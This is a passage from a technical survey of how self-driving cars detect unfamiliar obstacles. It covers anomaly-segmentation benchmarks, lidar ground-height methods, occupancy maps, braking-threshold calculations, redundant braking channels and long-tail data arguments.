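Yan and Elger point out that the near-perfect result on Fishyscapes Static is less impressive than it looks, because the test objects are pasted in, just like the training outliers. On the real obstacles of Fishyscapes, the ranking depends on the measure. Their own method, trained without outliers, reaches the highest AP, but a method trained with outliers has a much lower FPR95, 2.52%.

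No method is best on every benchmark, and some that do well on one do badly on another. PixOOD, the best on RoadAnomaly, has an FPR95 of 54.33% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Hölle and colleagues therefore argue for consistency across benchmarks, and they report the lowest average FPR95 for their own method, 2.5% over five benchmarks. That result is strong but not clearly the best, because their table lists UNO's average as 3.52% when the four rates it shows for UNO average 2.4%. Their own method averages 2.8% on those four benchmarks.

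### What an error rate of 2.11% means on the road

*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) lists OodDINO first in its comparison of methods on RoadAnomaly, with an AP of 95.21 and an FPR95 of 2.11%. The comparison doesn't include PixOOD, which has a slightly higher AP.

At a false-positive rate of 2.11%, a two-megapixel image in which nearly every pixel is ordinary would have about 42,000 ordinary pixels wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. In the simulated camera image from earlier sections, an adult 25 metres away fits in a box of about 50 by 14 pixels, so the wrongly flagged pixels would fill about 60 such boxes. RoadAnomaly's own images are smaller, at 1,280 by 720 pixels, and the same rate there gives about 19,000 wrongly flagged pixels.

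How much this matters depends on how much of the image is anomalous. If that share is a, the precision at this threshold is

0.95a / (0.95a + 0.0211(1 − a)).

When a sheep fills 10% of the image, 83% of the flagged pixels are correct, but when a box on the road fills 0.1%, only 4% are correct. Nearly every image a car records contains no anomaly, and any pixels flagged in those images are wrong.

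Rai and colleagues collected 12,480 video frames from China in which obstacles such as traffic cones and dustbins make up about 0.02% of the pixels. Their best method had a low FPR95, 3.90%, but an AP of only 2.13. At the FPR95 threshold, it flags roughly 200 ordinary pixels for each obstacle pixel it detects, because obstacle pixels are so rare.

The 95% figure can also be misleading, because it measures the share of pixels found, not objects. If the test images contain one cow of 100,000 pixels and five bricks of 1,000 pixels each, a method that finds the whole cow and none of the bricks detects 95.2% of the anomalous pixels.

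Finally, 60 images are very few. If one in 100 scenes a car meets is of a particular kind, a random set of 60 has a 55% chance of not including that kind. RoadAnomaly isn't a random set either. Ilyas and colleagues note that its images come from the web and show viewpoints unlike those of a car's camera.

### From pixels to objects

Many of the 42,000 wrongly flagged pixels may be thin outlines around ordinary cars and kerbs, or isolated specks. Software can group neighbouring flagged pixels and ignore groups that are too small or not on the road, so a large solid group in the lane counts for much more than the same number of scattered pixels.

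However, a size limit also removes real obstacles. In the simulated camera's image, a box 50 centimetres wide and 30 high covers about 120 pixels at 25 metres. For their tests on Lost and Found, Rai and colleagues left out all obstacles smaller than 225 pixels. The box would reach that size only within about 19 metres of the simulated camera. That distance is enough to stop from 30 mph on a dry road, but not from 45 mph. With a narrower field of view, the camera would show the box at that size from farther away.

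Ilyas and colleagues trained a detector to draw boxes around unfamiliar objects instead of working pixel by pixel. They point out that an ordinary detector learns to treat such objects as background and so may draw no box around them. Methods that score only the boxes a detector has already drawn cannot find the objects it missed. One of these methods, VOS, found 16 of 557 obstacles on the small-obstacle set. Ilyas and colleagues used an image generator to insert objects into street scenes and trained their detector to recognize them as an extra category.

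| Test set | Objects found | Objects missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 474 | 83 | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 419 | 312 | 1,222 |
| Lost and Found | 1,245 | 683 | 2,565 |

This detector found 85% of the objects on RoadObstacle but only 57% on RoadAnomaly, where it also produced about three false detections for every correct one. RoadAnomaly is harder partly because it contains dense groups, such as flocks of sheep, though a car that detects half a flock will probably still stop. Even so, the object counts are much less reassuring than the best pixel scores, partly because the methods differ.

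### Checking several frames

A real obstacle stays in place from one frame to the next, while some false alarms flicker. Suppose a method flags a real obstacle in 90% of frames and a harmless patch of road in 10%. If the software requires a flag in at least two of three frames, it keeps 97% of the obstacles and only 3% of the harmless patches. At ten frames a second, waiting for the third frame takes 0.2 seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels less than 3 metres in that time.

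The real gain is smaller because consecutive frames tend to contain the same errors, as in the earlier example of a person with a cart.

The results for video are mixed. On Lost and Found, the best video method tested by Rai and colleagues had a better FPR95 than the best single-image method (6.22% compared with 22.81%), but it did worse on a measure that counts whole objects (14.70 out of 100 compared with 46.67). On another dataset, going from two frames to eight lowered the AP from 65.29 to 16.92. The researchers suspect this happened because the frames were about a third of a second apart. A car at 30 mph moves 4.5 metres in that time, so consecutive images have less in common than those from a car's own camera would.

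### Unfamiliar objects in lidar data

Software has so far been much worse at detecting unfamiliar objects with lidar than with cameras, even though lidar measures an object's position directly. STU, one of the first real lidar datasets for this task, covers only clear daytime conditions. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) added night, rain and snow. Of its 12,661 lidar frames, 8,037 come from scenes with objects such as cardboard boxes, ladders and shopping carts on or beside the road, and the rest show ordinary scenes.

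LIDO has the lowest FPR95 on DriveOSS, 32.66%, with an AP of 4.44. The method with the highest AP, 12.57, has an FPR95 of 100%, meaning that it catches 95% of the unfamiliar points only by flagging everything. Finding the FPR95 threshold requires the correct answers, which a car on the road would not have, so Yan and colleagues also tested the methods with a threshold set on one group of scenes and applied to another. In that test, of all the points that LIDO flagged or that were unfamiliar, only 1.07% were both flagged and unfamiliar.

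A useful score ranks an unfamiliar point as stranger than an ordinary one in more than half of randomly chosen pairs. With maximum softmax on a network called P3Former, this happened in only 26% of pairs, so the network was usually more confident about the unfamiliar point. The same score on another network was right in 79% of pairs. An engineer therefore has to test a score with the network in the car and can't rely on its reputation alone.

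Adding cameras didn't reliably help. In one pair of networks, camera images improved labelling of known categories in familiar scenes but made all five unfamiliarity scores worse. These are early results on a new and difficult dataset, and each method used only single frames, so the results probably understate what a company with more data could achieve.

### Do these benchmarks test the safety problem?

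The camera benchmarks define an anomaly as anything outside the 19 categories of the Cityscapes street images, and "person" is one of those categories. A person lying in the road therefore counts as an ordinary object under the scoring rules, even if the network labels them as road surface. A method that flags them as strange gets a worse score. DriveOSS's object categories don't include people in unusual form either.

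This affects how researchers design their methods. Yan and Elger look for gaps in the road region and pass each one to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If CLIP matches the patch to a known category such as "a person" with more than 80% confidence, their software gives it a low anomaly score. That makes sense only if the main network has already found the person. Otherwise, the software discards the only sign that someone is there. A car could avoid this by treating CLIP's answer as a detection, but that would earn no credit on the benchmark.

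A more useful test would take people whom the main network has missed and measure how many of them the unfamiliarity score flags. None of the benchmark scores above measures this. Such a test could start with the simulated accident scenes by Gong and colleagues, in which networks almost completely failed to label a person on the ground.

Familiar things can also be dangerous, as the crash with the child in Santa Monica showed. Huang and colleagues distinguish anomalies from "pertinent entities", which are normal but critical to the driving task, such as a traffic light turning yellow. An inflatable figure on a shop roof, by contrast, is unfamiliar but harmless. The benchmarks count a pixel of an empty plastic bag the same as a pixel of a concrete block, although several of them consider only objects on or near the road.

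The benchmarks also don't measure how often a car would react unnecessarily. Suppose a company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 miles. At 30 mph and ten frames a second, a car records 12 million frames over that distance, so at most one of them may trigger a false alarm. A test with no false alarms on 60 independent images would show only that the rate is probably below one in 20. To check a rate of one in 12 million, the company would have to run the software over months of ordinary driving. A large fleet can supply that much driving, but public benchmarks so far don't include it.

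The required rate depends on how the car responds. Braking hard at every flag would cause constant phantom braking. But an imperfect unfamiliarity score can still be useful because, as in glare, a warning too uncertain to justify hard braking can justify slowing down. To decide whether to stop or steer, the car must also determine whether the object is solid and in its path, which it can measure without recognising the object.

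## Can a car avoid an object it cannot name?

To avoid a crate that has fallen off a lorry, a car only needs to detect something solid in its lane. Software can do this without a list of object categories. It can look for lidar points that stick up from the road, compare successive scans to find what moves, or divide the surroundings into small cells and predict which ones are occupied.

### From a lidar scan to the brakes

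Suppose a crate 60 centimetres wide and 40 high lies 45 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph. If the lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are about 8 centimetres apart at that distance, so roughly 39 of them hit the crate.

The software first has to find the road surface. *LOGOS* (Ming, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without any training. The method slides a window 4 metres square across the scan, 2 metres at a time. In each window, it calculates the average position of the points and the direction in which they vary least, which on a flat road is straight up. It starts close to the vehicle and rejects any window that doesn't fit smoothly with its accepted neighbours, so it doesn't treat a parked car as part of the road.

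It then calculates the height of each lidar point p above this surface:

h = Σ wⱼ (p − gⱼ) · nⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where gⱼ is the centre of window j, nⱼ is its upward direction, and the weight wⱼ is larger for nearby windows. On city roads, the software flags every point more than 5 centimetres above or below the surface. About 34 of the crate's 39 points would qualify.

The remaining steps are common in robotics. The software groups flagged points that lie close together and discards groups with too few points. It checks that each remaining group is still there in the next two scans, which takes 0.2 seconds. It then compares the group's position with the strip of road the car is about to cover, ignoring anything higher than the car's roof, such as a bridge.

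By now the crate is about 42 metres away. To stop in that distance, the car has to brake at

v² / 2d = 13.4² / (2 × 42) ≈ 2.1 metres per second squared,

which is moderate braking. If the crate had first come into view at 20 metres, the answer would be about 5.2, still below the 7 that the car can manage. The software never needed to identify the crate.

### Small and distant obstacles

Ming and colleagues tested their method on 1,270 scans from city streets and a mine. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with 1 being perfect. The method scored 0.966 on flat city streets and 0.957 on bumpy ones, but the obstacles in these tests include kerbs and pavements, which are long and easy to find. The method scored only 0.676 on small objects sticking up in the middle of the driving area, though most older methods scored below 0.4. On potholes and similar dips, it scored 0.345.

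The scores count points, so they don't directly give the share of obstacles a car would miss. A car can brake for a rock after finding half of its points. But the method also flags some road points, and enough of those in one place would look like an obstacle.

The number of points an object returns falls with the square of its distance. The crate that returns 39 points at 45 metres returns about 8 at 100 metres. A strip of tyre tread 10 centimetres high is harder to detect because only its upper half rises above the 5-centimetre threshold. At 60 metres the rows of beams are about 10 centimetres apart, so a single scan has only an even chance of hitting that half. A car at 70 mph needs about 70 metres to stop, so detecting the tread at 60 metres would be too late to stop before reaching it. Lowering the threshold would help with the tread but would also flag more bumps in the road.

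Thin objects have the same problem, and dark ones also return less light. *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a comparison of roadside lidars, reports that sparse points affect small and slender objects most.

### Measuring motion without a label

The software can estimate an object's speed without knowing its category. It matches the object's points in one scan with those in the next, then divides the distance they moved by the time between scans. Researchers call the result scene flow when it covers every point. As in tracking, a small position error between two scans can become a large speed error.

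A newer kind of lidar, called FMCW, directly measures how fast each point is approaching or receding. In *AevaScenes*, Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues (2026) used it to detect moving objects without training. Most of the researchers work for Aeva, which makes the sensor. Their software subtracts the car's own motion and keeps only points that still move at more than 0.7 metres per second along the line of sight. It groups nearby points, separates those with different speeds, fits one velocity to each group and tracks the groups over time.

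For moving vehicles 200 to 400 metres away, this method reached an average precision of 0.41 out of 1. At that range, an object returns only about 13 to 15 points. With a single scan and no speed measurements, three of the four trained detectors did worse, scoring 0.31 to 0.39, and the fourth scored 0.50. With speed measurements added, all four scored between 0.63 and 0.72, so the measurements help most when combined with training.

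The untrained method found almost no pedestrians. They return few points, and often move too slowly towards or away from the sensor to pass the threshold. Herzberg's crossing in Tempe illustrates the second problem. At 4.2 seconds before impact she was 82 metres ahead and nearly 7 metres to the left of the car's centre line, walking across at 1.7 metres per second. The part of her motion along the line of sight was about

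1.7 × 6.75 / 82 ≈ 0.14 metres per second,

a fifth of the threshold. This method would have discarded her as part of the background, whereas her change of position over the previous second was plain. A car with such a sensor therefore still has to compare scans.

Speed measurements improve that comparison. They reduced the scene-flow error for moving points beyond 200 metres by 23% to 55%, depending on the network, but still left an error of about 50 centimetres. Over a tenth of a second, that would mean a speed error of about 5 metres per second.

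### Occupancy from cameras

An occupancy map shows which parts of the space around the car are filled, whatever fills them. To make one, the software divides that space into small cubes and predicts whether each is empty. Some systems also predict occupancy flow, the velocity of whatever fills each cube. The planning software can then work out where an object will be a second later and check whether the car's path would cross it there.

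Lidar measures some of the filled cubes directly, but a camera does not measure distance. A network has to infer it from the image, and it learns to do so from recorded scenes in which another sensor measured the distances. Camera-based occupancy does not require naming an object, but it still depends on training examples. *OccAny* (2026) notes that the leading supervised networks do remarkably well when the test scenes resemble the training scenes, and treats other scenes as an open problem.

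*ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an existing network processed a scene containing a piece of clothing unlike anything in its training data. The network kept only a few scattered cubes of the clothing and marked the rest as empty space. The paper's own version reconstructed the clothing well, but it still scored low at flagging unfamiliar objects. Its average precision was about 28 out of 100 on test images with artificial objects and 8 on images with real ones, even though a flag within 80 centimetres of the object counted as correct.

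On the SemanticKITTI street scenes, VoxDet, one of the best networks, scored 46.7 out of 100 for overlap between predicted and real filled space, but only 2.3 for people. No network in the comparison scored above 3.7 for people. Neither of VoxDet's scores shows how often a person would be missing from the map altogether. The measure is very strict with small objects. If a person is two cubes deep and the network places them one cube too far back, the score drops to 33. The measure also gives no credit for a person whom the network registers as filled space but labels as a pole, though the car would avoid both. The overall score cannot be used instead, because roads, pavements, buildings, vegetation and open ground make up 89% of the filled space.

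Camera-based occupancy also depends on having every view. *M²-Occ* (2026) reports that existing methods fail when the image from one camera, such as the front one, is missing.

Tesla has used occupancy in Smart Summon, which moves an empty car through a car park towards its owner. According to Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026), a February 2025 update added an occupancy network to improve the car's response to moving gates. In November 2025, Tesla added object detections from a separate network. This suggests that occupancy alone wasn't enough, though the descriptions don't specify what it had missed. NHTSA investigated Smart Summon and closed the case because incidents were few and minor, but Electrek reports that the agency stressed it had not ruled out a defect.

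### Why the category still matters

A plastic bag and a rock can fill the same cubes. A car that treats them alike must either brake for bags or drive into rocks. Lidar may help tell them apart, since a bag flutters and changes shape, but a bag caught on something in the road may lie still.

The category also helps to predict movement. Suppose a person and a bollard both stand 1.5 metres from the edge of the car's path. Both have a velocity of zero, so occupancy flow predicts that both will stay where they are. But at a normal walking pace, the person could reach the path in about 1.1 seconds, while a car at 30 mph needs almost 2 seconds to stop. The car should therefore slow down or move over for the person and can ignore the bollard.

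Uber's software made the opposite mistake in Tempe by treating unidentified objects as static. It would be safer to assume that an unidentified object might move in any way its size and measured motion allow. But a car that assumed this about every signpost would make very little progress in a city.

### When to brake for an uncertain object

The first section's rule was to brake when the probability p of a real hazard exceeds F / (F + M), where M is the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. That rule leaves out the vehicle behind, which can hit a braking car whether or not the hazard is real. Braking then costs F in either case, and driving on costs p × M on average. If braking would prevent the collision, the car should brake when

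p > F / M.

We assume that the harm from a collision rises with the square of the impact speed, so if hitting a rock at 30 mph does 100 units of harm, hitting it at 60 mph does 400. We also assume that braking hard with nobody behind does 0.1 units of harm, from the discomfort.

If another vehicle is following 25 metres behind and can brake equally hard, its driver has to react within 1.9 seconds at 30 mph, or 0.9 seconds at 60 mph, to avoid hitting the car. Suppose 2% of drivers react too late at 30 mph and 50% at 60 mph. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds at 60 mph hits the car while going about 23 mph faster than it, which counts as about 60 units of harm on the same scale. Suppose the rarer crashes at 30 mph count as 50. The expected harm from braking is then 1.1 units at 30 mph and 30.1 at 60 mph. These numbers are invented, but they show how the threshold moves.

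| Speed | Brake hard if p exceeds, with nothing behind | Brake hard if p exceeds, with a vehicle 25 metres behind |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 60 mph | 0.025% | 7.5% |

On an empty road, the car should brake more readily at the higher speed, because hitting the rock would do more harm. With a vehicle close behind, it should brake less readily. If the software puts the chance of a rock at 3%, the car should brake hard in every case except at 60 mph with a vehicle close behind. If the object might be a person instead, and hitting a person is ten times as bad, the chance needed to justify braking hard in that case falls to 0.75%, so at 3% the car should brake there too.

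The car can also start by braking gently. At 60 mph with a suspicious shape 100 metres ahead, it could brake at 2 metres per second squared for one second. It would cover about 26 metres in that time and could then stop in another 44 by braking hard, which leaves 30 to spare. The vehicle behind would gain only a metre on it in that second, and its driver would have seen the brake lights. The lidar would have made ten more scans, the last with almost twice as many points on the object. The car can't do this if the software first notices the shape at 50 metres, so longer detection range reduces false alarms as well as misses.

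### Phantom braking

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that braked for no apparent reason. It had received 354 complaints, and the investigation covered an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars (NHTSA, 2022). When NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, the investigation covered 695,000 cars, and the agency had received 1,182 complaints but counted no crashes or injuries (NHTSA, 2026).

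Tesla drivers reported that their cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph at highway speeds with nothing in front of them, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds*. The cars were using driver assistance, and their automatic emergency braking was not involved. Complaints rose after Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021. Radar may have been preventing false alarms, but complaints also rose after Tesla announced a recall over phantom braking that year, so publicity may explain part of the increase.

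Tesla sent out software updates in early 2022. Reported phantom-braking incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026, and Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* reports that NHTSA saw little risk of rear-end collisions. But a higher threshold for braking could also reduce complaints, and complaints don't show whether the updated software misses more real hazards.

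Trucks have a worse record of false braking. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that when NHTSA began investigating false braking in Freightliner and Western Star trucks in 2023, it had 24 reports involving a crash, 13 alleging an injury and one involving a death. In late 2026 Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks whose radar software reverted to the wrong setting for the radar's position. The trucks could then brake for slow or stationary objects in the next lane, and because those objects were real, a better classifier would not have helped.

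NHTSA has also announced that it will delay the 2029 deadline for its passenger-vehicle emergency-braking standard by two years. The agency said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

Designers can suppress false alarms by waiting for more scans, braking gently at first, or delaying hard braking until the last moment it can still work. If the hazard is real, each of these leaves the car less distance to stop. Uber's one-second delay was an extreme example. At 60 mph, a car travels 8 metres during even a 0.3-second wait for confirmation.

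### A second braking channel

An independent emergency-braking channel runs alongside the main software and can apply the brakes on its own. It usually follows a simple rule. For example, it might calculate how hard the car must brake to avoid whatever is ahead, and apply the brakes when the result exceeds 5 metres per second squared. At 30 mph, that happens 18 metres before the object, and a car that then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 13 metres. Because the channel acts this late, it rarely interferes with normal driving. In Tempe, Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as such a channel, but Uber had switched it off.

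If the main software misses one obstacle in 100 and the second channel also misses one in 100, both miss the same one in 10,000 cases, provided that their failures are independent. If the failures have a correlation ρ and each channel misses with probability p, the chance that both miss is

p² + ρ p (1 − p).

| Correlation | Obstacles both channels miss, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,090 |
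| 0.5 | 5,050 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes joint misses 11 times as common.

The channels' misses can be correlated even if the channels share no parts. Suppose one obstacle in 100 is hard for any sensor, such as a low, dark object in fog, and each channel misses half of these. If each also misses about 0.5% of the other obstacles, its overall miss rate is still 1%. If the channels fail independently within each group, both miss the same quarter of the hard obstacles on average. That gives about 2,500 joint misses per million obstacles, 25 times as many as if the channels were fully independent. Nearly all the joint misses are hard obstacles, for which the car most needs a second channel.

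*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, allows for this. It requires only that joint errors be at most c times as frequent as they would be if the two channels erred independently. In the example above, c is about 25, and the second channel still cuts misses from 10,000 per million to about 2,500. Establishing c for real roads is difficult. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below one in 10,000, a company would need to test its system on about 30,000 real obstacles without a joint miss.

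The second channel also adds its own false alarms. If either channel can trigger braking, phantom braking roughly doubles. If both have to agree, false alarms become rare, but the car misses nearly 2% of obstacles when failures are independent. With three channels, a majority vote and independent failures, the car would miss about 300 obstacles per million and have fewer false alarms too.

*HALO* (2025) describes a racing car that detects objects in three ways: by clustering lidar points, by running a neural network on lidar data, and by radar. Its software combines the results into a single best estimate instead of taking a vote. The clustering and the network fail in different ways, since only the network depends on training examples. But both rely on lidar, so only the radar can detect an object that returns no laser light.

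### Several sensors or cameras alone

Developers that combine different types of sensors claim that the sensors' failures are less correlated because each type relies on different physics. Waymo presents its cameras, lidar and radar as complementary. Mobileye goes further with a design it calls True Redundancy, in which one subsystem drives with cameras alone and another with radar and lidar. Mobileye argues that it can validate each subsystem separately, with far less driving than a single combined system would need, but that saving depends on c being small.

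Tesla claims that cameras alone can supply the geometry. When it removed the ultrasonic parking sensors from new cars in 2022, it said that its camera-based occupancy network would replace them. Radar can cause phantom braking, as in the Paccar trucks, but complaints about phantom braking rose after Tesla gave up radar, so removing the sensor does not necessarily prevent the problem.

A second network that uses the same cameras but is trained only on occupancy may detect a crate that the first labels as road, but both will miss the crate if glare hides it. Lidar and radar can still detect it, provided that the software doesn't discard their measurements because the camera network found nothing there. In Yan and colleagues' lidar tests, adding cameras made some scores for unfamiliar objects worse, which suggests that merging the data early can undo the benefit of extra sensors. A separate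 lidar or radar channel that can trigger braking on its own avoids this problem but causes more false alarms.

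## Will more data, simulation or reasoning models cover the rare cases?

A car can avoid a crate without identifying it, but it still has to recognise a person who might step into its path or a lane that a road crew has closed. Developers try to get more examples of rare cases by recording more driving or generating artificial scenes, or to make up for missing examples by using models that have already learned about the world from text and pictures. How well this works depends on how many kinds of rare event they have yet to record, which they can roughly estimate from the recordings they already have.

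### How many kinds are still missing?

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 oddities, and engineers have sorted them into kinds, such as a mattress in the lane or a motorcyclist lying in the road. For 300 of the records, no other record shows the same kind. Now shuffle the records and look at the last one. Its kind is missing from all the others only if it is one of those 300, so the chance of that is

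300 / 10,000 = 3%.

If the cars keep driving in the same conditions, the next oddity has the same chance of being of a new kind as the last one in a shuffled pile, about 3%. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

A car may respond well to something new, so the 3% is not a failure rate. The figure also depends on how finely the engineers sort what the cars encounter. A person in an inflatable dinosaur costume could count as a new kind or as another "person in a costume". The figure no longer applies once the fleet moves to a different city or drives in its first winter.

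With a heavy tail, more records reduce this chance slowly. A common model, the Zipf distribution, ranks the kinds from most to least frequent and gives the i-th kind a probability proportional to i^(−β). The closer β is to 1, the heavier the tail. After T records, a kind has probably turned up if its probability is above about 1/T. Adding up the probabilities of all the rarer kinds gives

chance that the next oddity is new ∝ T^(−(β−1)/β).

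With β = 1.25, collecting ten times as many records lowers the chance that the next record is of a new kind from 3% to 1.9%. But about 1,900 of the fleet's 100,000 records are now the only one of their kind, up from 300 of 10,000.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares severe crashes to large lottery prizes. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably find no million-dollar prize and might conclude that none exists. Severe crashes are also too rare to appear often in the data, but they account for much of the harm.

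Collecting more data helps less when the danger is spread across many kinds of rare situation. In each of two hypothetical cities, a car meets a dangerous and unfamiliar situation once every 10,000 miles. The first city has 100 kinds of such situation, each occurring once in a million miles, and the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles. After ten million miles, a company in the first city has met practically all the kinds, about ten times each. A company in the second has met only 1% of them, so even fixing every one perfectly would cut the rate of surprises by just 1%. The Good-Turing estimate would distinguish the two cities, because it uses the share of incidents that are the only one of their kind. Each company would have logged about 1,000 incidents, but that share would be almost zero in the first city and 99% in the second.

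Koopman thinks real roads have a very heavy tail of rare cases, partly because ordinary things combine in ways that change what a car should do. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the post of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but if a road worker is holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. A hundred ordinary things can form 161,700 combinations of three, although most need no special response. Koopman's view is plausible, but he doesn't measure the tail.

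He also doubts that retraining always works. He cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. The reason for the failure is still unknown, but he speculates that end-to-end training makes unwanted driving behavior harder to correct.

His definition of an edge case is less convincing. He counts every mistake that doesn't come from an equipment fault as an edge case, reasoning that the system must have had too little training on that situation. Under that definition, edge cases can't run out until cars stop making such mistakes, so we can learn little about rarity from the claim that they are here to stay. But his practical standard is reasonable. A company doesn't have to catch every case, only enough of them that people can accept the remaining risk. He thinks meeting that standard is "easily a decade away", if anyone can do it at all.

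### How many miles without a failure?

Even when a company has trained its software on a rare situation, it needs a lot of evidence that the training worked. If the chance of a failure is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result called the rule of three. Ruling out a rate of one failure in 100 million miles at that confidence takes 300 million failure-free miles.

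Safety in specific situations is harder to show. Suppose a car meets a person lying in the road once in a million miles, and the company wants to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such encounters. It needs 3,000 encounters without a failure, or three billion miles. Waymo's cars would have had about 271 such encounters in the 271.3 million miles they had driven by the end of June 2026. Even a perfect record would show only that the failure rate was probably below 1.1%. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 encounters. Strictly, the count also restarts with each software update, since a new version can lose an ability the old one had.

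### Mobileye's argument that learning slows in the tail

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), two executives of the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, argue that a network needs far more data to learn a rare kind of case than it takes to record one example. They show this with a simplified network. In T training examples, a rare kind with probability p appears about pT times, and each appearance pushes the network in the right direction, so the signal grows as pT.

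The noise comes from ordinary driving. A driver can often pass an obstacle on the left or the right with equal safety, but the recording shows only one choice. Even if the network already gives each choice the correct probability, every such example pushes it towards whichever one the driver happened to make. These pushes cancel on average but leave a random drift that grows as √T. In a network whose inputs have d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each push affects what the network has learned about a particular rare kind. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

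pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).

The ratio has to be at least about 1 for reliable learning, so T must be at least 1/(dp²). A kind that is ten times as rare needs 100 times as much data. If the rare kinds follow a Zipf distribution, the error falls as

error ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

This exponent is half the exponent for recording the kinds. With β = 1.25, halving the chance of meeting an unrecorded kind takes 32 times as much data, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much.

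The result assumes a network with one hidden layer and training data in which nine in ten examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers. The correct answers for the rare examples can be random, so learning one need not help with any other. Real rare events are more closely related, so a network that has learned to stop for a fallen tree has learned something useful about a fallen lamp post. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, without proof, that deep networks do even worse than their simple one.

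The companion essay *Driving The Long Tail* (2026) claims that reducing a model's loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ would take 10⁴⁰ times as much data and a model 10⁴⁰ times as large. It assumes an exponent of 0.1 and attributes values below 0.1 to the "Chinchilla law" for language models. But *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), which derived that law, estimated an exponent of about 0.28 for data. Values below 0.1 match an earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). An exponent of 0.28 would require roughly 10¹⁴ times as much data, which is still out of reach. Both laws describe how well a model predicts text, though, not how often a car fails.

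Mobileye has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells systems that combine separately built parts, competes with companies that rely on end-to-end training, and published the essays alongside an announcement of its own tools for rare cases. However, the position dates back to at least 2016, when Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua described cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples, in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They say their analysis doesn't rule out end-to-end learning.

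Their best argument doesn't depend on the exponent. Suppose a system fails every time it meets a fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic. Training does little to correct failures on rare postures like this one, and the average time between failures may still look good. But the failure is reproducible, so the next motorcyclist who falls that way faces the same danger.

### The case for scaling anyway

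The best argument for collecting more data is that a network doesn't need to see every kind of object if it learns something the kinds have in common. As the data grows, the chance of meeting a kind the network hasn't seen falls slowly, but the chance of mishandling it can fall much faster.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) provides some evidence that more data and larger models improve path planning in general, but it doesn't give separate scaling results for rare events. NVIDIA trained the same small driving model on between 100,000 and two million video segments, keeping the number of training steps fixed. The error in the model's planned paths fell consistently as the data grew. A model with 14 times as many parameters had an 11% lower error than the small one. NVIDIA measured both results on recordings from regions it had left out of the training data, which is a fair test of general driving.

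Waymo's researchers found a similar pattern in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Using 500,000 hours of driving data, they found that their model's predictions and its driving in simulation improved steadily with more computing power. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injury crashes also shows that a system trained on a lot of data can work well on real streets, although lidar, maps and independent braking contribute to that record.

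The closest thing to direct evidence on unusual scenes is *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the robotaxi developer Motional. When the researchers limited roadworks to 20% of the training clips, their model's score for planning a path through held-out unusual scenes fell from 73.09 to 68.12 out of 100. More unusual data therefore helped, but the limit also made the training set smaller, so they can't tell whether variety or quantity mattered more. None of these studies measures how quickly failures disappear for events that happen once in a million miles.

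### Searching the recordings

A large fleet has probably recorded many rare scenes that nobody has noticed. Engineers can search for them with neural networks that convert images and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture of a wheelchair and the word "wheelchair" get similar numbers. The software compares a query with every stored image and ranks the images by similarity. Engineers can then label the best matches and add them to the training data.

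*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers, from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, combined 423,798 street images from 11 existing collections. Annotators spent eight months searching every image by hand for 90 rare categories, such as people with crutches, animals and hand trolleys. The 30 rarest categories each appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images.

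The best search tool without special training reached a mean average precision of 14.27 out of 100 on the held-out test images. For a category that appeared in K images, the tool's first K results contained 18% of them on average. Searching with example pictures instead of words scored 8.31. Training one of the weaker tools on the new labels raised its score from 9.14 to 12.06. The tools confused medical staff with ambulances, open bonnets with open boots, and dirty windscreens with fog.

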